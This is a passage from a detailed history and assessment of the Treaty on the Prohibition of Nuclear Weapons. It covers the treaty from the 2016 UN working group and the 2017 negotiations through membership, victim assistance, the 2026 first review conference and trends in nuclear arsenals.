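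This choice of forum made the treaty possible. The Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a decision, had not held negotiations under an agreed programme for two decades. In the General Assembly, each state, including the United States, has one vote. But the Assembly can only call a conference and invite states to it, and the resulting treaty binds only the states that join. A majority could therefore write a ban but could not impose it on other states.

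| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2015 | General Assembly sets up the working group | 138 | 12 | 34 |
| 19 August 2016 | Working group adopts its report | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| 27 October 2016 | Assembly's disarmament committee backs talks on a ban | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| 23 December 2016 | General Assembly confirms the decision | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| 7 July 2017 | Negotiating conference adopts the TPNW | 122 | 1 | 1 |

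### The 2016 working group

The group met in Geneva for 15 days between February and August 2016, and the Thai ambassador Thani Thongphakdi chaired it. No nuclear-armed state attended, but many of their allies did. The group's report, the United Nations' *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016), describes several possible routes. Many states still wanted a full convention with a timetable and inspections, though the report says the convention's details would be hard to negotiate without the nuclear-armed states. Others proposed a framework agreement, to which governments would add protocols one by one.

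Twenty-four states, most of them American allies, wanted to continue with existing measures, such as the test ban and further Russian and American cuts, until the world reached a "minimization point", with very few warheads left and a reliable system of inspection. Governments would negotiate a final treaty only after that.

The majority preferred a ban that could begin at once. The report calls this an "interim or partial step" because it would leave the destruction of weapons to later negotiations. The idea came from a Brazilian paper, and Kmentt, whom Williams quotes, sums it up as "prohibition now, elimination and verification later".

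Acheson (2016) writes in *OEWG recommends the General Assembly ban nuclear weapons in 2017* that on the last day Australia demanded a vote on the report, which all the other delegations had believed was settled. Australia objected that the draft made the group appear to have reached consensus. The draft had only "recognized" widespread support for recommending talks in 2017, but Australia's demand backfired. Since there would be a vote anyway, supporters of the ban amended the sentence so that the group itself made the recommendation, and won by 62 votes to 27.

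Acheson counts at least 107 states in favour of the talks, far more than the 68 that voted for the report. The larger figure includes all members of regional groups that had endorsed the idea, 97 states in total (54 African, 33 Latin American and Caribbean, and 10 South-East Asian). Arms Control Today's *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations* points out that not all of them were present for the vote.

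### Pressure on the allies

Ten days before the committee vote in October, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper describing efforts to ban nuclear weapons or delegitimise deterrence as "fundamentally at odds with NATO's basic policies on deterrence". ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* quotes the main requests, which were to vote no, "not to merely abstain", and to stay away from any negotiations.

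American officials saw nothing improper in this. One told Williams that it was "being straight with your partners in a nuclear alliance". They also had practical worries, such as sharing secret nuclear plans and secure offices with a country that had joined a ban. Thomas Countryman, a State Department official, defined success as keeping allies out of the talks and the treaty. The paper is good evidence that Washington feared for the unity of its alliances, because a government that expected the ban to have no effect would hardly have made this effort.

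The United States wanted the Dutch government to vote no, while the Dutch parliament, after a petition with 40,000 signatures, wanted it to vote yes. DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands abstains in UN nuclear weapons vote* (2016) reports that the Netherlands was the only NATO member to abstain.

The UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016) lists each state's vote in December. Norway, which had hosted the first humanitarian conference, voted against the talks, as did Japan. Among the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted no, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea did not vote. The list also shows three NATO members, Albania, Estonia and Italy, voting yes. This was more likely a mistake than a change of policy, because none of them went to the negotiations.

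### Four weeks in New York

Elayne Whyte Gómez, Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva, presided over the talks, which took place from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017. *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Mukhatzhanova, 2017) gives a detailed account. Mukhatzhanova attended as an adviser to Chile's delegation, so she saw the talks up close, but from the side that wanted a treaty.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa led the negotiations and pushed for a short text that they could finish that summer. Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela wanted to add a disarmament programme with deadlines, but found little support. Representatives of about 100 non-governmental organisations took part. Setsuko Thurlow and Sue Coleman-Haseldine, the Aboriginal speaker from the Vienna conference, addressed the delegates.

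Whyte Gómez circulated a first draft on 22 May. Delegates went through it paragraph by paragraph, then split into four groups at the end of June to settle the hardest points. She issued a final draft on 3 July, and two days later she resisted nearly all further changes. Some delegations asked why they were meeting if their comments made no difference. But most feared that reopening one article would undo agreement on the rest, and they wanted to finish on 7 July.

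On the first day, the American, British and French ambassadors or their deputies appeared before journalists outside the hall to oppose the talks. UNIDIR (2023) writes that the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies "boycotted the negotiations". The American officials whom Williams interviewed again rejected that word, and she argues that the treaty's supporters deliberately excluded the nuclear-weapon states. Supporters were content to proceed without them, but the General Assembly had opened the conference to every state. Washington had also asked its allies not to join, so "boycott" fits American conduct in 2017 rather well, even if the five nuclear-weapon states did not coordinate their positions.

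The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, requested a vote on the final text and cast the only vote against it. Singapore abstained because it had too little time and the conference had not accepted its proposal on the passage of nuclear weapons through a country's territory. Sweden and Switzerland had serious doubts but voted in favour.

### What the treaty forbids

The preamble of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* adopts much of the argument made in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna. It says that the consequences of nuclear weapons "cannot be adequately addressed" and cross national borders. It mentions the suffering of the hibakusha, using the Japanese word, and of people affected by nuclear tests, and it recognises that nuclear activities have disproportionately affected indigenous peoples. It states that any use of nuclear weapons would violate the laws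 of war, a conclusion the International Court of Justice had stopped short of in 1996.

A preamble creates no duties, but lawyers use it to interpret the rest of the treaty. The duties begin with Article 1, whose seven clauses list what each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to do. That phrase rules out the exception the judges had left open for a state whose survival is at stake. The table compares the clauses with what states without nuclear weapons had already promised in the NPT.

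| Clause | What a member may never do | Existing promise in the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons | Not to make or acquire them |
| (b) | Transfer them, or control over them, to anyone | None, since this duty falls on the five nuclear-weapon states |
| (c) | Receive them, or control over them | The same |
| (d) | Use or threaten to use them | None |
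| (e) | Assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids | None |
| (f) | Seek or receive help in doing what the treaty forbids | Not to seek help in making them |
| (g) | Allow anyone to station, install or deploy them on its territory | None |

Many members already belonged to regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, Africa and other areas, so even clause (g) was familiar. For these states, the bans on threats and assistance were the main new obligations.

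The clause banning threats to use nuclear weapons caused an unexpected dispute. Mexico, Sweden and Switzerland argued that the UN Charter already forbids threats of force, and that repeating the rule for one weapon might weaken it for others. But the Charter's rule covers a threat against a particular state in a particular crisis. Most delegations also wanted to ban the standing threat to retaliate, on which deterrence depends, and they prevailed.

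For an allied state, clauses (e) and (g) matter most. Clause (g) would require the Netherlands to remove the American bombs from its territory. Clause (e) is vaguer, because the treaty does not define assistance. Dall (2017), a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute in London, reports that many supporters think it covers any military planning that involves nuclear weapons. He concludes that the treaty is incompatible with NATO membership as long as these weapons remain central to the alliance's defence. Some supporters believe that a NATO member could join the treaty if it distanced itself from alliance statements endorsing nuclear use. Williams finds this unrealistic because deterrence is so deeply built into NATO's planning.

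### Transit, financing and tests

The working group had listed transit (the passage of nuclear weapons through a country's waters, ports or airspace) among the activities the treaty could ban. Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and others wanted to include it. Austria and Mexico replied that nobody could check compliance, since a government cannot tell what a passing submarine is carrying. A transit ban would also have affected the United States far more than Russia, because American submarines patrol the Atlantic and Pacific. Whyte Gómez left the ban out. Cuba, Ecuador and Peru announced that they would still treat transit as a form of prohibited assistance, but the conference did not agree on that reading.

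Article 1 also does not mention financing, although it was on the working group's list. Fihn, Bolton and Minor wrote in Just Security that the ban on assistance with producing nuclear weapons "would cover financing". That reading is plausible, but each member can decide for itself whether a bank's loan to a missile manufacturer counts as assistance.

Sweden and Switzerland feared that banning nuclear tests in the new treaty would give governments an excuse to neglect the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which still needed eight ratifications to take effect. Iran and Cuba wanted to go further than the 1996 treaty and forbid computer simulations and subcritical tests, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The final text's ban on testing uses only the word "test", which Cuba, Iran and Nigeria said they would read as covering all forms of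 testing.

Delegates also split about evenly over whether a member should be able to leave. Article 17 allows a state to withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice, compared with three in the NPT. If it is at war when the twelve months end, it remains bound until it is no longer a party to the conflict.

Most of the remaining articles deal with procedure, but Articles 6 and 7 require members to help victims and clean up contaminated land.

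### Inspections for states without nuclear weapons

Article 3 relies on the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out under the NPT. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and inspectors check that none has gone missing. A second, voluntary agreement called the Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and access, so they can also look for undeclared material.

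A TPNW member must at least keep the safeguards it had when the treaty took effect in January 2021. If it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, it must start negotiating one within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months. Sweden, Switzerland, Chile, New Zealand and others wanted to require the Additional Protocol as well, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt refused. Under a compromise that Ireland proposed, a state that already had the protocol must keep it, but other states don't have to adopt it.

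### How a nuclear-armed state would join

Article 4 offers two routes, which Borrie and colleagues call "destroy-then-join" and "join-then-destroy". In the first, a state would destroy its weapons, join the treaty, and help an international authority verify that nothing remained. This route follows the example of South Africa, which dismantled its bombs in secret around 1990 and then let inspectors reconstruct what it had done.

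The second route allows a state to join while it still has warheads. Suppose that a country with 200 of them deposits its ratification on 3 October 2029. The treaty takes effect for it 90 days later, and it would then have to do the following:

1. On 1 January 2030, take all its warheads out of operational status. The ban on nuclear threats applies from the same day, so the country gives up deterrence before it has dismantled anything.
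2. By 31 January, tell the UN secretary-general that it owns nuclear weapons, and whether another country keeps any on its territory. Article 2 does not ask how many.
3. By 2 March, submit a plan with a timetable for the verified and irreversible elimination of its whole weapons programme, including the factories and laboratories.
4. Negotiate the plan with an international authority, which passes it to the next meeting of the treaty's members for approval.
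5. Destroy the last warhead by 1 January 2040. The treaty left this deadline to the first meeting of its members, which set it at ten years in 2022, with a possible extension of up to five. The country must report on its progress to every meeting and pay for the verification.
6. Start negotiating a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency no later than the day it completes the plan, and bring the agreement into force within 18 months. This agreement must give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material, which in practice means accepting the Additional Protocol.
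7. Formally declare that it has met its obligations, and keep the safeguards permanently.

A country that only hosts another state's weapons must have them removed promptly, and the 2022 meeting set a limit of 90 days.

The treaty leaves the hardest technical questions to the authority in step 4, which it does not name. The authority could be an existing organisation, a new one or a committee of the members, and a different body could carry out the inspections. Inspectors would need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one. They would also need to be confident that the country had not hidden a few warheads. South Africa's case offers limited guidance because the country had at most ten weapons. The treaty also does not specify what happens if the authority and the country cannot agree on a plan.

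Mukhatzhanova doubts that any nuclear-armed state would join the treaty first and disarm afterwards. She expects that such states would want to settle the terms with each other, and might then join it together.

### Does the treaty verify too little?

At the start of the June session, the Netherlands said it would not accept a treaty that conflicted with its NATO obligations, lacked adequate verification or undermined the NPT. According to the United Nations, the Dutch representative told the conference on 7 July that the text could not be verified and that this harmed its credibility.

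Supporters reply that nobody could have written detailed rules for dismantling warheads without the states that own them. ICAN had in any case cared more about stigmatizing nuclear weapons than about inspections. These are good answers on warheads, because governments that have never built a bomb would have been guessing at a detailed inspection plan, and the nuclear-armed states would have rewritten it.

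They don't excuse the weakness of Article 3, which covers states without nuclear weapons and had nothing to do with the absent powers' secrets. Some of the ban's own supporters blocked the higher standard. But the allies share the blame, since many of the strongest advocates of the Additional Protocol were European governments that had stayed away from the negotiations. Their absence made it easier for Brazil and Egypt to prevail, and these European governments then criticised the result.

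### Does it conflict with the NPT?

NATO said in September 2017 that the treaty risked undermining the NPT and its inspections. One version of this worry is that a country such as Iran could leave the NPT, join the TPNW instead and still claim to have renounced the bomb. It would gain little, because Article 3 of the TPNW would require it to accept safeguards and Article 1 would forbid it to build a weapon. The TPNW's preamble also calls the NPT the "cornerstone" of disarmament and non-proliferation.

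Article 18 is more awkward because it says that the TPNW does not affect a member's obligations under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Critics can read this as putting the TPNW above the NPT. That concern is mostly theoretical, since the NPT does not oblige anyone to possess or host nuclear weapons. The clause is a bigger problem for a military alliance whose members have agreed to take part in nuclear planning.

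George Perkovich, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a political fear that the ban would divert attention and effort from the system that has kept most countries from getting nuclear weapons. Mukhatzhanova also expected more bitterness at NPT meetings. However, the next review conference, in 2022, failed because Russia objected to a passage about the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

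### Was it too fast?

Williams thinks the talks may have been the quickest disarmament negotiations in history. The landmine and cluster munition treaties each took over a year, and even New START, which involved only two governments, took 11 months. She thinks supporters put momentum ahead of membership and left out details that the treaty needed. She also takes up a suggestion by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino that the humanitarian effort was a "missed opening". Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich describe the nuclear-weapon states as "protesting powerlessly outside the negotiation room", and note that the negotiators lost those states' technical expertise.

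World Politics Review's *Why the New Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is So Polarizing* confirms that the speed of the negotiations was largely deliberate. The leading states feared that their opportunity would pass. Donald Trump had just taken office, North Korea was testing missiles, and a longer negotiation would have given delegations more time to quarrel.

More time would probably not have persuaded the nuclear-armed states to join. After the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they had no intention of ever joining, according to JURIST's *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty* (2017). More time would not have satisfied the Dutch either. Another year might have produced better verification rules, but any treaty that banned nuclear threats and the hosting of nuclear weapons would have conflicted with NATO policy.

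Haste may have lost the treaty the support of some states between its supporters and opponents, as Singapore said openly. Sweden and Switzerland voted for the text despite its weak safeguards, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) did not list them as signatories as of March 2026. Membership by technically capable, respected countries like these would have made the ban harder to dismiss. The talks also had no preparatory committee or expert group, whereas the negotiators of the 1996 test ban could draw on two decades of work by scientists.

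### Does it put pressure only on democracies?

Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, said on the first day of the talks that a ban would take weapons from "those of us that are good" and leave them with "bad actors" such as North Korea. Müller and Wunderlich have discussed the same imbalance, and the events of 2016 partly bear it out. Dutch citizens could organise a petition and their parliament could push a reluctant government to join the negotiations, while no Russian petition had any prospect of doing the same.

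Kmentt's answer, that change is more likely to start in democracies, explains the imbalance but does not remove it. The treaty's text adds to the difficulty for a government considering disarmament. Arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow require both sides to cut together, but Article 4 has no such condition. A British government that joined alone would have to disarm whatever Russia did. If it changed its mind, it would have to wait a year to withdraw, and longer if it was at war by then. Several nuclear-armed states could agree among themselves first and then join together, as Mukhatzhanova expects, but disarmament would then result mostly from their agreement rather than from the treaty.

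### The Nobel Peace Prize

On 6 October 2017, less than three weeks after the treaty opened for signature, the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded ICAN the Peace Prize. It cited ICAN's work to draw attention to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and its "ground-breaking efforts to achieve a treaty-based prohibition of such weapons".

The committee acknowledged in its announcement that a legal ban would not by itself eliminate a single weapon, and that neither the nuclear-armed states nor their closest allies supported it. It said that the next steps had to involve the nuclear-armed states, and called on them to negotiate the gradual, balanced and carefully monitored elimination of almost 15,000 warheads. That is closer to the convention ICAN had originally campaigned for than to the treaty it had just helped to win. When Fihn and Thurlow accepted the prize in Oslo that December,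 the American, British and French ambassadors sent their deputies.

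## 2018 to 2026: the treaty's membership and its help for victims

In 2021, the year the treaty took effect, Alicia Sanders-Zakre and Beatrice Fihn of ICAN proposed three tests of its success: whether members carry out their obligations, whether more states join, and whether states outside the treaty begin to follow its norm. The third test depends on nuclear-armed states and their allies, a few of which have sent observers to the treaty's meetings. The first two depend on governments that have joined or easily could, so they show what a ban can achieve without the nuclear-armed states.

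### Seventy-five members

Most governments join the treaty by signing it and then ratifying it, usually with their parliament's approval. The TPNW opened for signature on 20 September 2017 and needed 50 ratifications to take effect. As the total approached 50 in October 2020, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified, saying they had made a strategic error and urging them to withdraw. None did, and on 24 October Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify. The treaty took effect 90 days later, on 22 January 2021.

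The number of members had reached 65 by the first meeting in June 2022, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Putin's Saber-Rattling, 65 Nations Condemn Any and All Nuclear Threats* (2022), and 73 by March 2025, according to UN Geneva (2025). In November 2026 it stood at 75, allAfrica reports, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified. Growth has slowed in every period:

| Period | Members at the end | New members per year |
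|---|---|---|
| September 2017 to October 2020 | 50 | 16 |
| October 2020 to June 2022 | 65 | 9 |
| June 2022 to March 2025 | 73 | 3 |
| March 2025 to November 2026 | 75 | 1 |

The landmine convention had more than 140 members at about the same age, when it held its own first review conference in 2004.

Of the 73 members in March 2025, 26 were in Latin America and the Caribbean, 17 in Africa, 14 in Asia, 11 in the Pacific and 5 in Europe. The European members were Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See, none of which belongs to NATO. Joining changed little for Latin American governments, because their regional treaty already banned nuclear weapons.

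African states also have a regional treaty and had all endorsed talks on a ban. Yet fewer than a third had ratified by 2025, and most of the states that have signed without ratifying are African. Slow procedure explains this better than opposition does. A small foreign ministry handles many treaties, and a ban on weapons the country will never own is seldom urgent. Some members can't easily afford to send anyone to the meetings. Donor governments paid for 24 delegates to attend the 2023 meeting, according to the TPNW Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Djibouti, Madagascar and Mozambique have indicated that they are about to join, according to the blogger Avi Perera in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (2026).

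Other governments stay out as a matter of policy. The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* reports that Germany's delegate, attending the 2022 meeting as an observer, said joining "would collide with our membership in NATO". Sweden voted for the text in 2017 but joined NATO in 2024. Neutral Switzerland also voted for the text, but its government has repeatedly decided against joining the treaty. Egypt and Saudi Arabia voted for it and sent observers in 2025, but they have not signed. Both are near Israel, which has nuclear weapons, and Iran, whose nuclear programme has worried them for years.

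About 155 states could join the treaty without giving up nuclear protection, excluding the nine nuclear-armed states and the roughly 30 countries that rely on their weapons. Around two-thirds of the 155 have at least signed, so membership growth was bound to slow. The slowdown would matter less if a NATO country had joined recently, but none has joined.

### Who has to help the victims

The treaty also requires its members to help people whom nuclear weapons have harmed. In the UNIDIR report *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund*, Atwood and Delaflora Cassol (2026) call Articles 6 and 7 "among the most innovative aspects" of the treaty. Under Article 6, a member must provide medical care and psychological, social and economic support to people under its jurisdiction who have suffered from nuclear use or testing. It must also take steps to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 gives members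 a right to seek help from one another "where feasible", and obliges those "in a position to do so" to give affected members technical, material and financial help.

The first duty therefore falls on the country where the victims live. Kazakhstan has to care for people exposed to Soviet tests, and Kiribati for people exposed to British and American ones. Critics object that this puts the burden on the countries that were harmed. According to the United Nations summary, the treaty also requires any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons to give affected members adequate assistance, but no such country has joined, so this clause currently binds nobody.

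Article 6 makes the affected state responsible for helping victims, as the landmine and cluster munition treaties do. This is practical because the affected state runs the clinics and can find the patients, and a sick person in eastern Kazakhstan can't wait for Moscow to accept liability. Article 6 also leaves other states' legal duties intact, so a country that joins does not give up any claim against the state that tested there.

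That answers the legal objection but not the financial one. The phrase "in a position to do so" lets each donor decide what it can afford, and many of the richest countries are outside the treaty. The bill can be large. In the Marshall Islands, which sent only an observer in 2025, a tribunal awarded more than $2 billion for damage from American tests but had a fund of only $150 million to pay from. If the country joined, it would take on a duty to clean up atolls that the United States contaminated, and in return could ask for help from countries that are mostly poor themselves.

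Some countries that tested nuclear weapons pay compensation under their own laws. During the review conference, France's National Assembly voted to expand support for people harmed by French tests in Algeria and Polynesia, according to ICAN.

Japan's experience shows that the legal definition of a victim affects who gets help. Masako Wada of Nihon Hidankyo, who survived the Nagasaki bombing as a toddler, described this experience at a UN meeting on 1 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Survivors won laws in 1957, 1968 and 1994 that gave them health checks and allowances. However, people who returned to the cities more than two weeks after the bombings, such as evacuated children who had lost their parents, cannot get a survivor's certificate and receive nothing. Japan also treats the payments as social security and refuses to compensate for the dead. Wada wants compensation because it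 would make the state admit responsibility for the war. The TPNW does not define who counts as affected and refers to assistance rather than compensation, so it leaves both matters to its members.

### Kazakhstan and Kiribati

Much of the help in Kazakhstan predates the treaty. A 1992 law gave payments and other benefits to people living around the Semipalatinsk test site. Over the following two decades, Kazakh, Russian and American teams secured plutonium that Soviet scientists had left in the site's tunnels. A 2023 law set up a special zone to control the most contaminated land. These measures show that the government takes the problem seriously, but they are weak evidence that the treaty changed its conduct. The Qazaq Nuclear Frontline Coalition's *From Harm to Justice* (2026), which a community group published in June, describes continuing damage to health and the environment and proposes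 ways to carry out Articles 6 and 7.

Kiribati has far fewer resources. Britain and the United States exploded 33 nuclear devices on or near two of its islands between 1957 and 1962. With a population of about 130,000, the country can hardly be expected to employ its own specialists in radiation medicine. Its main contribution has been diplomatic. Kiribati and Kazakhstan lead the members' working group on victims, and in 2023 they presented the first General Assembly resolution on the subject. Later resolutions led to the meeting where Wada spoke, which was open to every UN member, including the nuclear-armed states. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the delegates that no single model would suit every country and that support must not end when a project's funding does.

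In 2022 the members adopted the Vienna Action Plan, which calls for affected states to assess the damage and write national plans with budgets and deadlines. Every member must declare whether it has ever owned nuclear weapons, but reporting on help for victims is voluntary. As a result, nobody can total the patients members have treated or the land they have made safe. This makes the first of ICAN's tests hard to apply where it matters most.

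### A Russian missile range and an American compact

Compliance with the treaty's prohibitions is easier to check, and Kazakhstan's has been questioned. Russia rents part of the Sary-Shagan range there to test missiles. In April 2023 it fired an intercontinental missile from southern Russia, and the dummy warhead landed at the range. Article 1 forbids members to help anyone develop nuclear weapons, and the dispute is over whether providing the range counts as help.

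Kazakhstan could argue that a missile is not a nuclear weapon. The TPNW does not define "nuclear weapon", and the Latin American treaty of 1967 expressly excludes a missile that can be separated from its warhead. But Russia's intercontinental missiles exist to carry nuclear warheads, and testing them helps keep its nuclear threat credible. If the term covers such missiles, Kazakhstan, which presided over the 2025 meeting, is breaking the treaty; if it does not, the treaty lets members help to improve arsenals that they have promised to stigmatise. No court or inspectorate is responsible for deciding which reading is correct. Under Article 11, members consult each other about disputes, and their regular meetings may help to settle them.

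Williams raises a similar doubt about Pacific states whose compacts of free association make the United States responsible for their defence. Her list wrongly includes the Philippines, which has an ordinary defence treaty with the United States. The three compact states are Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. Palau is a member of the TPNW, and the other two attended the 2025 meeting as observers.

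Palau's compact forbids the United States to use, test or store nuclear weapons there, but it allows nuclear-capable ships and aircraft to visit without revealing what they carry. This is compatible with the TPNW because the negotiators left out a ban on transit. It is less clear whether a country that leaves its defence entirely to a nuclear-armed state is encouraging that state to make nuclear threats on its behalf. If the Marshall Islands joined, it would also face the same question as Kazakhstan, because American test missiles launched from California come down at Kwajalein, one of its atolls.

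### The scientific advisers

The members set up a Scientific Advisory Group in 2022, with up to 15 experts who report to them on nuclear arsenals, risks and effects, and on how to verify disarmament. Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton University, was one of its co-chairs in 2025. Small governments that have never had a nuclear weapons laboratory can now get technical advice without relying on the nuclear-armed states. The group also recommended a UN study of the effects of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand, both members of the treaty, proposed the study to the General Assembly, which set up a panel of scientists to carry it out. This is one of the clearest examples of the members' work having an effect beyond the treaty.

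### Why there is still no trust fund

Because most affected members cannot pay for care and clean-up alone, Kazakhstan and Kiribati have pressed for an international trust fund. In 2022 the members agreed to discuss whether a fund was feasible. In December 2023 they decided to take up the question in 2025 "as a priority", and their working group met five times in 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to cooperate with and assist other states parties*.

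The 2025 meeting again put off the decision on the fund. The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Weapons Ban Conference Chaired by Kazakhstan Concludes with Key Agreements* reported that delegates had approved a proposal to establish it, but they had only requested another report, with the aim of establishing a fund at the review conference "if feasible". On 1 September 2026, three months before the conference, Malta (2026) was still calling for the members to set one up there.

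Atwood and Delaflora Cassol list the governments' concerns. A fund has to protect the treaty's authority, meet real needs and attract enough money to last. They set out three ways of creating one:

- **The UN's disarmament office runs it.** The office already has staff and accounting systems, but it would have the final say over projects. States outside the treaty could contribute. The General Assembly or the secretary-general would have to approve the arrangement.
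- **The members run it themselves.** They would choose the donors and the projects. They would also have to build an administration and cover its costs out of the fund.
- **The members proceed in stages.** They would first collect data on needs and possible donors, and then choose one of the other two models or start with a temporary fund.

Members would like money from rich outsiders, and could reasonably ask a country that tested nuclear weapons to contribute. But that country might then present its donation as a substitute for disarmament or compensation.

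Even a successful fund would probably be small. The Atwood and Delaflora Cassol report compares existing funds. The fund attached to the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, gives at most $100,000 for a one-year project. The UN fund for victims of human trafficking gives up to $20,000 for one year or $60,000 for two. Grants of that size could pay for training doctors or surveying contaminated land, but not for decades of cancer treatment or the cleanup of an atoll.

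### The first review conference

The members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Xolisa Mabhongo, the ambassador of South Africa, which had given up its own nuclear weapons, presided. About a quarter of the members had missed the 2022 meeting and about a quarter missed the 2025 one, but turnout was better in 2026. Melissa Parke (2026), who directs ICAN, writes in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* that more countries took part than at any earlier meeting, along with about 1,000 people from non-governmental organisations. Perera counts 46 observer states, up from 31 the year before.

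The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration criticizes "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and calls nuclear weapons a threat "to the security of every state", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

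This language goes beyond the humanitarian argument of 2013 and 2014, which avoided the question of whether deterrence works. The change had already begun by the 2025 meeting. Austria had earlier coordinated a report on how nuclear weapons endanger the members' own security (Kuramitsu, 2025, *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers*). The members now claim their own security interests, which makes it harder for nuclear-armed states to dismiss them as idealists. But they have also taken on a harder argument, because proving that deterrence is a fallacy requires more than doctors' evidence that nobody could treat the casualties of a nuclear war.

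Consensus was easier to reach in New York than at an NPT review conference, which needs the United States, Russia, China and Iran to accept the same text. The governments that met in New York had already agreed on the main question and disagreed about money. This difference favors the TPNW when supporters contrast its consensus with the NPT review conference earlier in the year, which was the third in a row to end without agreement.

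On that subject they agreed to establish a "voluntary mechanism on international cooperation and assistance", in the words Parke quotes, and deferred the trust fund. According to Perera, the UN's disarmament office will keep a database that matches requests for help with offers, and a committee will continue work on the fund. The conference also adopted guidelines on assistance suited to victims' age and gender, after Malta consulted governments and affected communities on them. It made the Scientific Advisory Group permanent and agreed on a work plan to bring more states into the treaty.

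The outcome is close to the third of Atwood and Delaflora Cassol's options, in which members find out what is needed before they create a fund. This order is defensible because an empty fund would reflect badly on the treaty and disappoint the people it was meant to help. But a database cannot produce offers of help, and because the mechanism is voluntary, no government has to make one.

Six months earlier, Laura Rose Brown (2026) had warned against this kind of result in *Defining Success at the First Review Conference*, a paper for the British think-tank BASIC. She argued that the conference should be judged by improvements in people's lives, and that more feasibility studies and open-ended talks would suggest that members could put off their duties indefinitely. She asked for clear benchmarks, a shared understanding of who pays, and a decisive role for affected communities. By that standard,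 the members have set up much of the system for helping victims but have yet to show that it helps them much. Their next meeting, which Indonesia will chair, is due to open on 27 November 2028, more than six years after they first agreed to discuss a fund.

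## 2018 to 2026: effects on nuclear-armed states, their allies and investors

ICAN's remaining test of the treaty is whether states outside it begin to follow its norm. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has promised to give up its weapons, and several are enlarging their arsenals. The treaty's supporters point to smaller changes among investors, allied governments and international organisations. Some of these changes are real, though it is seldom clear how much the treaty contributed to them.

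### More usable warheads and fewer limits

When ICAN won the Nobel Prize in 2017, the world had almost 15,000 nuclear warheads. By January 2026 it had 12,187, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates the size of the arsenals every year. Its last two estimates show the total falling while the number of usable warheads rises:

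| Warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |
| Available to armed forces | 9,614 | 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 3,912 | 4,012 |

Kristensen and Korda explain in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. They expect new warheads to outpace dismantling soon. Part of the rise in usable warheads reflects new information about Russia's existing forces, so a single year's figures are weak evidence of a trend, but the nuclear-armed states' plans also suggest an increase.

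China is expanding its arsenal fastest, from about 600 warheads to 620 in a year, and has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos. Even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now. North Korea has perhaps 60 and enough material for at least 30 more. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 in 2021, two months after the TPNW took effect. It also plans to buy 12 aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, a role the Royal Air Force gave up in 1998. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal. Britain and France have stopped publishing how many warheads they have.

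New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the main limits for another year, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes President Trump telling a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me". But the United States had still not answered when the treaty expired, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) reports that Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, which refuses to negotiate because its arsenal is so much smaller. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* judges that the United States and Russia both seem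 ready to deploy more weapons.

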